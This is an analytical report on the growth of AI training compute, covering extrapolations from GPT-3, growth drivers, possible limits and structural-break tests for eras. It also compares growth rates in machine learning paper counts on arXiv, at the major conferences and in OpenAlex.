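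The overall trend for notable models includes many small systems not meant to compete on size. In 2023, the table runs from PeptideBERT, a biology model with 4.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, to Gemini Ultra, with about a billion times as much. In the fit to 428 models, release date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The fitted rate describes the average trend and is a poor guide to any single model's compute.

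### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Another way to check a growth rate is to use it to predict the training compute of newer models from that of an older one. Epoch AI did this in 2024, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in May 2020 and comparing the predictions with its estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The last two rows of the table extend the calculation to xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

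| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Predicted at 4× a year | Predicted at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

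Up to July 2025, the largest runs stayed between the two predictions, and training compute grew by an estimated 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Over the same period, OpenAI's old rate of doubling every 3.4 months would have led to a run of about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, some 170 times the estimate for Grok 4.

GPT-6 Astra has the highest training compute estimate in Our World in Data's December 2026 data, but it falls below both predictions. It used less than twice as much compute as Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier. Training compute grew by an average of 3.6× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI allows for a threefold error even in its most reliable estimates, and an error that large could put GPT-6 Astra on the 4× line but not on the 5× line.

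This may be an early sign of slower growth, but there are too few recent data to be sure. About half of all notable models have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or a little more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as "Spud". The estimate assumes a company could use 300 megawatts of chips for one three-month run at 40% utilisation. Runs of that size would also be below the 4× line from GPT-3.

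But GPT-3 is an awkward starting point because it was well above the trend. The largest language model before it was Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020, at 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Growth of 4× a year from Meena would give about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in September 2026, very close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Growth of 5× a year would give 4.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, which is still too high. The dashboard's rate of 5× a year comes from a line through the five largest language models at each date since 2020, so it doesn't depend on any one starting point. It relies heavily on older data, though, because data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges.

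The test also makes the trend look easier to predict than it was. Epoch AI derived the 4× and 5× rates partly from models released after GPT-3, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Using only models released up to June 2020, it found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. A forecaster using those rates in 2020 would have expected the largest training run of July 2025 to use between 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a fiftyfold range.

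### What drives the growth

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by training time, peak chip speed and utilisation, so the growth rates of these four factors also multiply. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the first three for the ten largest models at each date since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and chip speed 1.41×. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, training time for a third and chip speed for the rest.

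Those three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, while training compute grew 4.2× a year. The two differ because some models lack a figure for one or more of the factors. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had an estimate.

The same pattern appears over a longer period. According to OpenAI, AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics chips for five to six days, or about 260 chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million. Grok 4's training used almost a million times as many chip-hours as AlexNet's and performed about 1,100 times as much computation per chip-hour. Together, these account for the billionfold increase in compute.

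Most of the growth has come from higher spending, which paid for more chips and longer runs. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5× a year, while AI chips' performance per dollar has improved 1.49× a year since 2023. The product of these rates is 5.2× a year, in line with the growth in training compute.

Spending may also explain why the largest models grew faster before 2018. Epoch AI suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. OpenAI reports that most leading results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and that large projects in the next two years used 10 to 100. Beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to build. Epoch AI calls this explanation plausible but isn't confident in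 it.

### Which drivers may run out

Longer runs are likely to stop contributing first. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. A run that lasts *L* years has to start *L* years earlier, with the chips and methods of that time. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *r* a year, the effective amount of training is proportional to

*L* × e<sup>−*rL*</sup>

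A longer run adds training time but gives up more of the improvements that waiting would have brought. The expression is largest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35×. That makes *r* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Training time has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then slow from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Companies could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

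Leading developers' computing capacity can grow faster than the world's only while their share of the total keeps rising. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's capacity grew about 4× a year through 2025, while the world's grew about 3×. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power. Starting from 20%, their share would double in two and a half years at those rates and reach about 80% within five. The limit would come sooner if other leading companies grew as quickly. The five best-resourced developers already had somewhat under half of the world's capacity, so together they could sustain growth of 4× a year only until about 2028.

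After that, their growth would depend on chip production. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that worldwide capacity has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. New supply is growing more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023.

Faster chip production would require enormous sums. In 2018, OpenAI reasoned that limits were far away because the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on all hardware. By 2026, annual investment in AI chips and data centres alone was approaching a trillion dollars. Epoch AI calculated that once the leading developers had used up their headroom, growth of 4× a year would require this investment to more than double every year, which it thought feasible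 only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Epoch AI's dashboard, by contrast, describes current trends as set to continue through 2030. The two views differ little, because the shift to slower growth could come between about 2028 and 2030, depending on how many developers compete for chips.

Earlier forecasts of a slowdown came too soon. In 2022, CSET wrote that growth might already be slowing because training was expensive and the supply of chips was limited. Sevilla and colleagues gave similar reasons for the slower growth they saw among the largest models, including the chip shortage of 2020–22. During the shortage, graphics chips sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the list price. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling did end, as CSET expected, but the largest runs kept growing by about 4× a year until at least mid-2025.

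A lack of hardware doesn't seem to explain the modest size of the largest known run in 2026. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, which was already operating in December 2025, could complete about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days. Together, those runs would use roughly 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about 50% more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Companies' budgets were also still growing quickly. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Developers may have chosen to use more of their capacity for experiments and for serving users.

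That choice leaves them some room to enlarge their final runs even if chip supplies tighten. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, so a company in that position could make its largest run about ten times bigger by giving up its experiments. At 5× growth a year, that would keep the trend going for only another 17 months.

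## Do the compute data show separate eras?

The compute data show one clear change, around 2010, when the growth of training compute rose from about 1.5× a year to more than 4×, though the exact year is uncertain. The evidence for a further era of unusually large models, which Sevilla and colleagues dated from late 2015, is much weaker, and Epoch AI has since replaced the category that defined it. For the largest models, the statistics instead suggest that compute growth slowed around 2018.

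### How the 2022 study drew its three eras

Sevilla and colleagues plotted 121 models on a logarithmic axis and fitted a separate line to each of three groups.

| Era | Years | Models in the fit | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Deep Learning | 2010–2022 | 72 "regular-scale" models | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-Scale | September 2015–2022 | 16 "large-scale" models | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

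The earliest era averages one model every three years. Sevilla's team saw no jump in compute at its end and didn't search for the date when the trend changed. They based the 2010 boundary mainly on the history of research methods. Starting the later era in 2012 instead changes its doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months when the fit includes every model.

The Large-Scale Era runs alongside the Deep Learning Era instead of replacing it. From late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, the team saw some models far above the rest, and they gave these a trend of their own. They first picked the models by eye. Then they looked for a numerical rule that would pick the same ones, and settled on a score that compares each model with others of similar date:

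*z* = (log *C* − *m*) / *s*

Here *C* is the model's training compute, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of log compute among models published within two years of it. A model counted as large-scale if *z* was at least 0.76. If *s* is 1.5 orders of magnitude, a model qualifies when it uses at least about 14 times the compute typical for its date.

The rule was chosen to reproduce the selection, so it can't also be evidence that the selection was right. The number of large-scale models also varies between 16 and 20 across the study's tables. The researchers listed 13 models that could reasonably be classed as either large-scale or regular-scale, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. They wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models", and in their summary on Epoch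 AI's website they call the three eras one of the paper's "more speculative contributions".

### Are large-scale models a separate class?

Readers of the study soon objected that the researchers seemed to have given a different label to the models that used the most training compute each year. In response, the researchers repeated the analysis with lower thresholds, using the 83 models from 2016 to 2022.

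| Threshold for *z* | Large-scale models | Their doubling time (95% range) | Doubling time of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6–21.9) | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8–19.5) | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3–22.1) | 6.7 months |

Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the threshold made little difference. This is true of the doubling times, but a small change in the threshold raises the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32. If an empty gap separated two classes of model, moving the threshold within it would leave the count unchanged. The count does change, so the threshold falls within a continuous spread of models.

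The size of the large-scale group doesn't show that it is separate either. In a normal distribution, about 19 of the 83 models (22%) would lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, and the rule picked 20.

The researchers also pointed to the gap between the two trends, which they put at two to three orders of magnitude. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the rule for dividing the models would produce about the same gap even if they all belonged to one class. The line through all models from 2016 to 2022 rises by 3.7 orders of magnitude and accounts for a third of the variation in log compute. If release dates were evenly spread, the standard deviation around that line would be about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Cutting a single normal distribution with that spread at 0.76 standard deviations from its mean produces two groups whose averages are 2.6 orders of magnitude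 apart.

A better argument for the split is that the remaining models continued the earlier trend. Their compute doubled every 5.3 months before 2016 and every 5.9 months afterwards, and the later trend line starts at 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, exactly where the earlier one ends. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers removed large models only from the later period. Removing the top fifth of models from the earlier period too would have lowered its trend line, and the two lines might not have met.

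They also offered an explanation from outside the data, arguing that from about 2016 large companies became willing to spend far more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends would have predicted. They cited rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These figures suggest large budgets, but they fall over time, which is odd for the start of an era of rising spending. The AlphaGo Zero estimate also predates Epoch AI's large downward revision of that system's compute.

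### The influence of two Go programs

Another objection was that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero made growth in the large-scale period look slow, because both came early in it and used so much compute. According to the estimates of the time, AlphaGo Master had used 22 times as much compute as any model before it. AlphaGo Zero then used twice as much as AlphaGo Master and held the record for almost four years. The researchers replied that they were sympathetic to treating the two as outliers. They said that removing the programs barely changed the central estimate of the growth rate but made it much less noisy.

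The effect is easiest to see among record-setting models, those that used more compute than every model before them. For 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found seven record-setters with the two Go programs in the data and nine without them, because later models no longer had to exceed AlphaGo Zero's compute to qualify. The fitted line accounted for 66% of the variation in log compute with the programs and 93% without them. The doubling time with the programs was 8.5 months according to the study's table, or a year according to its text, and 7.5 months without them.

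Models that set compute records otherwise seemed to support the three eras. Their training compute doubled every 19.9 months up to 2009 and every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016. The trend line for the next period, excluding the two Go programs, starts about 330 times higher than the previous line ends. That jump equals about five years of growth at the 2009 to 2016 pace, although outliers can easily dominate trends in records.

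### What newer data did to the 2015 boundary

In 2024, Epoch AI replaced the 0.76 threshold with its current definition of frontier models, the running top ten by training compute. The old score depended on the mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Adding many small models to the database lowers *m* and changes *s*, so a large model can gain or lose its label even though its own compute hasn't changed. Adding small models doesn't change the top ten.

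The measured growth depends considerably on the definition. From 2010 to May 2024, training compute grew 3.7× a year for large-scale models under the old definition and 5.3× a year for the running top ten. The exact cut-off matters much less, since any cut-off from the top five to the top twenty gives between 5.15× and 5.44×.

The new definition also drops the claim that the largest models form a separate category. Any record of models has a top ten, whether in 2011 or 2021, so the existence of frontier models can't mark the start of an era.

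Epoch AI's later table of notable models also undermines the choice of AlphaGo as the start of the Large-Scale Era. The table lists AlphaGo Fan, the version from October 2015, at 3.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014, used almost as much training compute, at 3.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. That is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for the 50 models in the table released within two years of SNM-skip, so it would easily have passed the 2022 threshold, ten months before the era is supposed to have begun.

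The 2015 jump disappears from the record, too. Between June and December 2014, the largest training run in the table grew almost 90-fold:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| SPPNet | June 2014 | 3.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| VGG16 | September 2014 | 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Seq2Seq LSTM | September 2014 | 5.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| SNM-skip | December 2014 | 3.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
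| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

No single step in 2014 raised the record more than about fivefold, and AlphaGo Fan then raised it by only 27%. A much bigger step came in September 2010, when the record rose 36-fold in 11 days, but nobody treats that jump as the start of an era. The largest runs grew very quickly in the middle of the decade, but nothing in the table supports putting a boundary in late 2015.

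### Four ways to describe a trend

Instead of choosing boundaries by eye, a researcher can fit several kinds of curve and compare them. Epoch AI did this in 2024 with four models of growth. If *y* is the logarithm of training compute and *t* is time in years, they can be written as follows:

- **Simple exponential:** *y* = *a* + *bt*
- **Kinked exponential:** *y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *t*\*)
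- **Discontinuous exponential:** *y* = *a* + *bt* before *t*\*, and *y* = *a* + *bt* + *d* + *c*(*t* − *t*\*) from then on
- **Hyperbolic growth:** *y* = *a* − *h* log(*t*<sub>s</sub> − *t*)

In the kinked model, the slope changes by *c* at the break point *t*\*, but the line has no gap. The discontinuous model also allows a jump of size *d* there. In the before-and-after regression from the first section, *d* is β<sub>2</sub> and *c* is β<sub>3</sub>.

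In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises continuously, with no break point. It doubles each time the remaining time until *t*<sub>s</sub> halves, and the formula gives infinite compute at *t*<sub>s</sub>. Nobody expects that to happen, but the curve is useful for describing growth that keeps speeding up without any boundary between periods.

A more flexible model always fits at least as well as a simpler one that it contains. The kinked model can copy the simple one by setting *c* to zero, so its error can never be larger. A fair comparison therefore needs a penalty for the extra parameters. Epoch AI's main measure was the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

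BIC = *p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *p* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is the likelihood, the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the fitted model assigns to the data. The model with the lowest BIC wins. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes

BIC = *n* ln(SSE / *n*) + *p* ln *n* + constant

where SSE is the sum of the squared distances between the data points and the fitted line.

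Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released from 2010 to May 2024. The natural logarithm of 333 is 5.8, so each extra parameter adds 5.8 to the BIC. A kinked line has two more parameters than a straight one, the change of slope and its date, so it has a lower BIC only if it reduces the squared error by at least 3.4%. A discontinuous line has three more parameters than a straight one, so the reduction has to be at least 5.1%.

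*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that a BIC difference below 2 is insignificant, 2 to 5 is weak evidence, and 5 to 10 is strong evidence.

### What the break models found

The table shows how each alternative compares with simple exponential growth in Epoch AI's 2024 results. A negative number favours the alternative.

| Sample | Kinked | Discontinuous | Hyperbolic | Break date in the kinked model |
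|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | +6.2 | +9.5 | +2.7 | December 2018 (November 2013 to October 2023) |
| Frontier models | −37.9 | −44.2 | +36.7 | January 2018 (December 2016 to January 2018) |
| Frontier models without AlphaGo Master and Zero | −20.9 | −19.2 | +39.1 | January 2018 (October 2016 to August 2019) |
| Ten largest language models | −14.9 | −15.5 | +18.7 | June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021) |

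For notable models, no alternative does better than steady growth, but the result isn't entirely secure. When Epoch AI refitted the growth models to 1,000 resampled versions of the data, the kinked model beat the simple one in 42% of them and the discontinuous model beat it in 46%. But the resampled break dates cover ten of the fourteen years in the data, so growth doesn't seem to have changed at any particular date. The interval for the growth rate after the supposed kink runs from 3.9× to more than 100,000× a year. Epoch AI required only ten machine learning models on each side of a break, and a line through ten scattered points near the end of the record can have almost any slope. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't rule out an acceleration.

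The result for frontier models is very different. Both curves with a break fit better than steady growth in every resampled dataset, and hyperbolic growth fits far worse. Growth slowed after the break, to about 4.2× a year if the two Go programs are excluded. In 2023, Lohn found a similar slowdown among models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record-holder, with a BIC difference of 32 in favour of a kink. That sample is sensitive to outliers. AlphaGo Zero, at its old figure of about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, raised the threshold for including later models to 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about 30 times higher than if Google's translation system GNMT had still held the record.

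The slowdown's existence is more certain than its date or shape. With the two Go programs included, the discontinuous model is clearly the best. Without them, the kinked model leads by only 1.7, which is insignificant by Lohn's rule, and the discontinuous model's break could fall anywhere from September 2014 to June 2020. Epoch AI also describes the same interval for the kink as an 80% range in the text of its page and a 90% range in the table.

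The evidence for a slowdown is good, but probably weaker than a BIC difference of 20.9 suggests. Epoch AI also used cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests how well a model fitted to nine of them predicts the tenth. Without the Go programs, the kink reduced the prediction error for frontier models only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the discontinuous model increased it to 0.54. For Google DeepMind's largest models, BIC favoured a discontinuity by 33.7, but the prediction error rose from 1.37 to 1.50, and Epoch AI kept the simple model. BIC also treats the models as independent, but a model joins the running top ten only by using more compute than earlier ones.

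Even if the slowdown is real, it doesn't support a separate Large-Scale Era. That era was supposed to begin with a jump in training compute in late 2015, but the best-supported change among frontier models is slower growth starting about two years later.

### Why a date chosen from the data needs stronger evidence

The standard test for a break at a known date is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow introduced in 1960. It compares one line through all the data with separate lines before and after the date:

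*F* = [(SSE<sub>1</sub> − SSE<sub>2</sub>) / *q*] / [SSE<sub>2</sub> / (*n* − *m*)]

SSE<sub>1</sub> is the sum of squared errors for the single line, and SSE<sub>2</sub> is the sum for the separate lines. The number of coefficients that may change is *q*, and the total number of coefficients in the model with a break is *m*. A large *F* means that splitting the data improved the fit by more than chance would normally explain.

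The usual threshold for *F* assumes that the researcher chose the date without looking at the data. Trying many dates and keeping the best one makes a false positive more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real increase is smaller, but still large.

Picking a date by eye from a chart has the same problem, because looking for the most obvious bend is an informal version of the same search.

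The remedy is to calculate *F* for every candidate date and test the largest value, a method that goes back to Richard Quandt in 1960. This search requires a higher threshold. *Nonstationarity II*, a textbook chapter, gives thresholds for a test of three coefficients over the middle 70% of the data. The largest *F* must exceed 4.71 for significance at the 5% level and 6.02 at the 1% level. With a date fixed in advance and a large sample, the thresholds would be 2.60 and 3.78.

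Ordinary statistical tables don't apply when testing for a break at an unknown date, because standard theory doesn't cover a parameter that exists only if the hypothesis of "no change" is false. Andrews (1993) explains this problem in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* and derives the distributions to use instead.

*Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures by Hansen (2012), shows how much the apparent significance of a break can depend on how it is calculated. Hansen tested a forecasting model of US economic growth for a break, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, and the largest test statistic was 27. If nothing had changed, a value that high would have a probability of about 1 in 3,000 for a date fixed in advance, or 1 in 125 after allowing for the search across dates. Hansen then corrected for the limited sample by simulating the test on artificial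 data without a break. This raised the probability to about 1 in 10, so the apparent break was no longer significant.

Economists disputed this point. In 1989, Pierre Perron argued that most major US economic series had followed steady trends interrupted only by the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973, and he treated both dates as known in advance. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews replied in 1992 that Perron had chosen the dates after seeing the data. When they let the data select the date and raised the statistical thresholds to account for this, the evidence for Perron's claim became too weak in several of the series. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests for breaks of unknown timing among three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years.

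In Epoch AI's results for notable models, a straight line has a better BIC than a line with a kink. An ordinary chi-squared test comparing the two gives a p-value of 0.011, but this overstates the evidence for the kink. The test assumes that the kink's date was fixed in advance, when it was actually chosen as the best fit among all the candidate dates.

The slowdown among frontier models passes a stricter test. Without the Go programs, adding the kink lowers BIC by 20.9. Because BIC penalizes extra parameters, twice the gain in log-likelihood must be larger than 20.9. Hansen gives a 1% threshold of 12.16 when one coefficient may change at an unknown date. The comparison is approximate because this threshold assumes a large sample and explanatory variables without a trend, and the explanatory variable here is time, which has a trend.

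These tests work poorly near the ends of the record because a line through very few points is unreliable. Hansen recommends not looking for a break in the first or last 15% of the data. A slowdown in 2025 or 2026, which the modest size of GPT-6 Astra might suggest, would be hard to confirm for the same reason.

Data from before a break can still be useful, even when the break is well established. Hansen cites work by Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showing that the best forecasts use all the data after a break and some from before it. The older data introduce a little bias but make the estimate less noisy. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, though, using only the data after the estimated break did about as well as more complicated methods.

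### How well the change around 2010 holds up

Sevilla's team chose 2010 after seeing the data, so this boundary must also meet the stricter threshold. Their doubling times are equivalent to growth of 0.17 orders of magnitude a year before 2010 and 0.63 afterwards. A 95% range is about four standard errors wide, so the standard errors of these rates are roughly 0.02 and 0.11. The difference between the rates is about four times its own standard error, and squaring that ratio gives a test statistic of about 16, above the 1% threshold of 12.16 for an unknown date. If the later period includes the large-scale models, the 95% range for its doubling time is much narrower, at 5.0 to 6.2 months, and the statistic exceeds 100.

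This rough calculation uses only 19 early models, but record-setting models show a similar change, which doesn't depend on AlphaGo or on the threshold for calling a model large-scale. Adding more little-cited papers to the dataset would probably widen the gap between the two doubling times, because Sevilla and colleagues expected it to lengthen the one before 2010 slightly and shorten the later one.

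The exact year of the break is less certain. Extended backwards, the study's Deep Learning line meets the earlier line at around the end of 2008. Models from before 2010 make up only 16% of the 117 in the two fits, so 2010 is barely inside the range of dates that a search could consider under Hansen's 15% rule. One could hardly distinguish 2008 from 2010 with a formal search, and the choice between 2010 and 2012 has to depend on evidence about how researchers worked.

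The change may have been gradual. *Nonstationarity II* notes that a test for a break at an unknown date also gives a positive result when the relationship changes slowly. In 2024, Epoch AI raised the possibility that the contrast between growth before and after 2010 reflects a gradual acceleration. There are too few early models to tell a gradual acceleration from a sudden one.

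## How fast has the number of machine learning papers grown, and what do the counts include?

Counts of machine learning papers have grown by between 9% and 58% a year, depending on which papers and years they cover. AI publications in one large scholarly database doubled about every eight years between 2013 and 2024, while submissions to one leading conference have recently doubled every year and a half. The scientific literature as a whole doubles about every 17 years. Growth speeds up and slows down at different times in different counts, so they don't give a single boundary between periods.

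### Preprints on arXiv

Authors who post a paper on arXiv choose a main subject category, such as cs.LG (machine learning), cs.AI (artificial intelligence), cs.CV (computer vision) or cs.CL (computation and language). They can also cross-list the paper in other categories.

Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, found that the monthly number of preprints in four arXiv categories doubled about every 23 months, or grew about 44% a year. The categories were cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.NE (neural and evolutionary computing) and stat.ML (machine learning within statistics). They were trying to predict which research topics scientists would combine next, using 143,000 papers posted from 1992 to 2020.

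The website MoClaw has more recent figures for a different group of categories, cs.AI, cs.CL, cs.CV and cs.LG. Together these grew from 17,635 papers in 2018 to 114,888 in 2025, or 31% a year. At that rate the count doubles every 2.6 years. MoClaw gives 2.3 years because it used the "rule of 70", which divides 70 by the percentage growth rate. That shortcut is accurate for growth of a few per cent a year but gives too short a doubling time at 31%.

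MoClaw's count leaves out two of Krenn's categories, adds two others and covers later years, so the drop from 44% to 31% doesn't show that growth slowed.

### Conference papers

The three major machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations). All three publish how many papers they receive and how many they accept.

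NeurIPS has the longest record. Paper Copilot's compilation *NIPS statistics*, which uses the conference's old name, lists 90 accepted papers in 1987 and 650 submissions in 2001. In 2025 the conference received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Sokolov and Kogan's *NeurIPS 2026* (2026) counts 7,896 papers in the 2026 main track, 49% more than a year earlier.

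The number of papers NeurIPS accepted is a poor measure of the field's growth in the conference's early years. NeurIPS accepted between 127 and 158 papers every year from 1990 to 2000, and a conference with a programme of fixed size will show no growth, however much research people are doing. The limit matters less now, since NeurIPS met in three cities in 2026 and ICML let authors publish in its proceedings without attending.

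ICML's submissions have grown faster. Wikipedia's article *International Conference on Machine Learning* lists 1,037 submissions and 270 accepted papers for 2015, while the official fact sheet (ICML, 2026) lists 24,661 submissions and 6,552 accepted papers for 2026. Much of that growth came in the last year, as Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,107 submissions for 2025. Sokolov and Kogan count 6,352 accepted papers for 2026, 200 fewer than the fact sheet, but using their figure would lower the yearly growth rate of accepted papers by only 0.4 percentage points.

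Submissions to ICLR grew fastest of all, though over a shorter period. *Record-Breaking Submissions*, a forum post by root, lists 4,955 submissions in 2023. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions in 2026, up 68% from the 11,603 that the conference's fact sheet (ICLR, 2026) gives for 2025.

Adding submissions across the three conferences would count resubmitted papers more than once, but counting only accepted papers avoids most of this duplication. The conferences accepted 12,254 papers in 2025 and 19,803 in 2026, an increase of 62%.

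### Records in a scholarly database

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers far more of the literature. It counts English-language AI publications in computer science listed in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. The total rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, when AI made up 40.9% of all computer science publications in the catalogue.

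This total of 258,000 includes several kinds of publication. The 2024 chart shows 124,000 journal papers, 62,500 papers in repositories such as arXiv and 62,000 conference papers, with books and other works making up the rest. The report's text gives the journal share as 62.8%, but 124,000 out of 258,000 is 48%.

NeurIPS accepted 4,035 papers in 2024, or 1.6% of the database total. A leading conference can therefore grow tenfold with little effect on the overall number of AI publications.

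### Growth rates compared

The table calculates every rate from the first and last counts:

growth per year = (last count / first count)<sup>1/years</sup> − 1

| Source | What it counts | First year | Last year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoClaw | arXiv preprints in four AI categories | 17,635 (2018) | 114,888 (2025) | 31% | 2.6 years |
| MoClaw | arXiv preprints in cs.AI | 3,407 (2018) | 45,131 (2025) | 45% | 1.9 years |
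| Paper Copilot; NeurIPS | NeurIPS submissions | 650 (2001) | 21,575 (2025) | 16% | 4.8 years |
| Paper Copilot; Sokolov and Kogan | NeurIPS accepted papers | 90 (1987) | 7,896 (2026) | 12% | 6.0 years |
| *International Conference on Machine Learning*; ICML | ICML submissions | 1,037 (2015) | 24,661 (2026) | 33% | 2.4 years |
| *International Conference on Machine Learning*; ICML | ICML accepted papers | 270 (2015) | 6,552 (2026) | 34% | 2.4 years |
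| root; ICLR | ICLR submissions | 4,955 (2023) | 19,525 (2026) | 58% | 1.5 years |
| root; ICLR | ICLR accepted papers | 1,575 (2023) | 5,355 (2026) | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Stanford HAI | AI publications in OpenAlex | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) | 9% | 8.2 years |

The growth rates vary partly because they cover different periods. NeurIPS's rates are low partly because they include slow early decades, and ICLR's are high partly because they cover only three recent years. But the rates still differ over the same years. From 2013 to 2024, NeurIPS submissions grew 24% a year and OpenAlex's AI publications grew 9%. From 2023 to 2025, submissions grew 32% a year at NeurIPS and 53% at ICLR.

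All of these rates are far lower than the growth rate of training compute. AI publications in OpenAlex increased 2.5-fold between 2013 and 2024. Over the same period, a quantity growing 4× a year, the low end of the range for training compute, would have increased about four-million-fold.

### What counts as an AI paper?

In MoClaw's figures, measured growth depends on which categories count as AI research. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of papers in the four-category group grew 6.5-fold, or 31% a year, while the number in cs.AI alone grew 13.2-fold, or 45% a year.

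The cs.AI count grew faster than the group because the share of the group's papers carrying that label rose from 19% to 39%, assuming MoClaw counted each paper in the group once. Multiplying the group's 6.5-fold growth by this doubling of the share gives the 13.2-fold growth in cs.AI. Researchers may have turned towards the subjects that cs.AI covers, or authors may have become more willing to add the label to papers they would have written anyway, but the count doesn't show which.

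Adding up category totals also counts cross-listed papers more than once. In a snapshot of about 1.8 million arXiv papers from all fields, 43% had more than one category and the average was 1.6, so adding the totals for every category would overstate the number of papers by about 60%. arXiv's computer science page, *Article statistics for 2025*, counts cross-listed papers together with those that have computer science as their main category.

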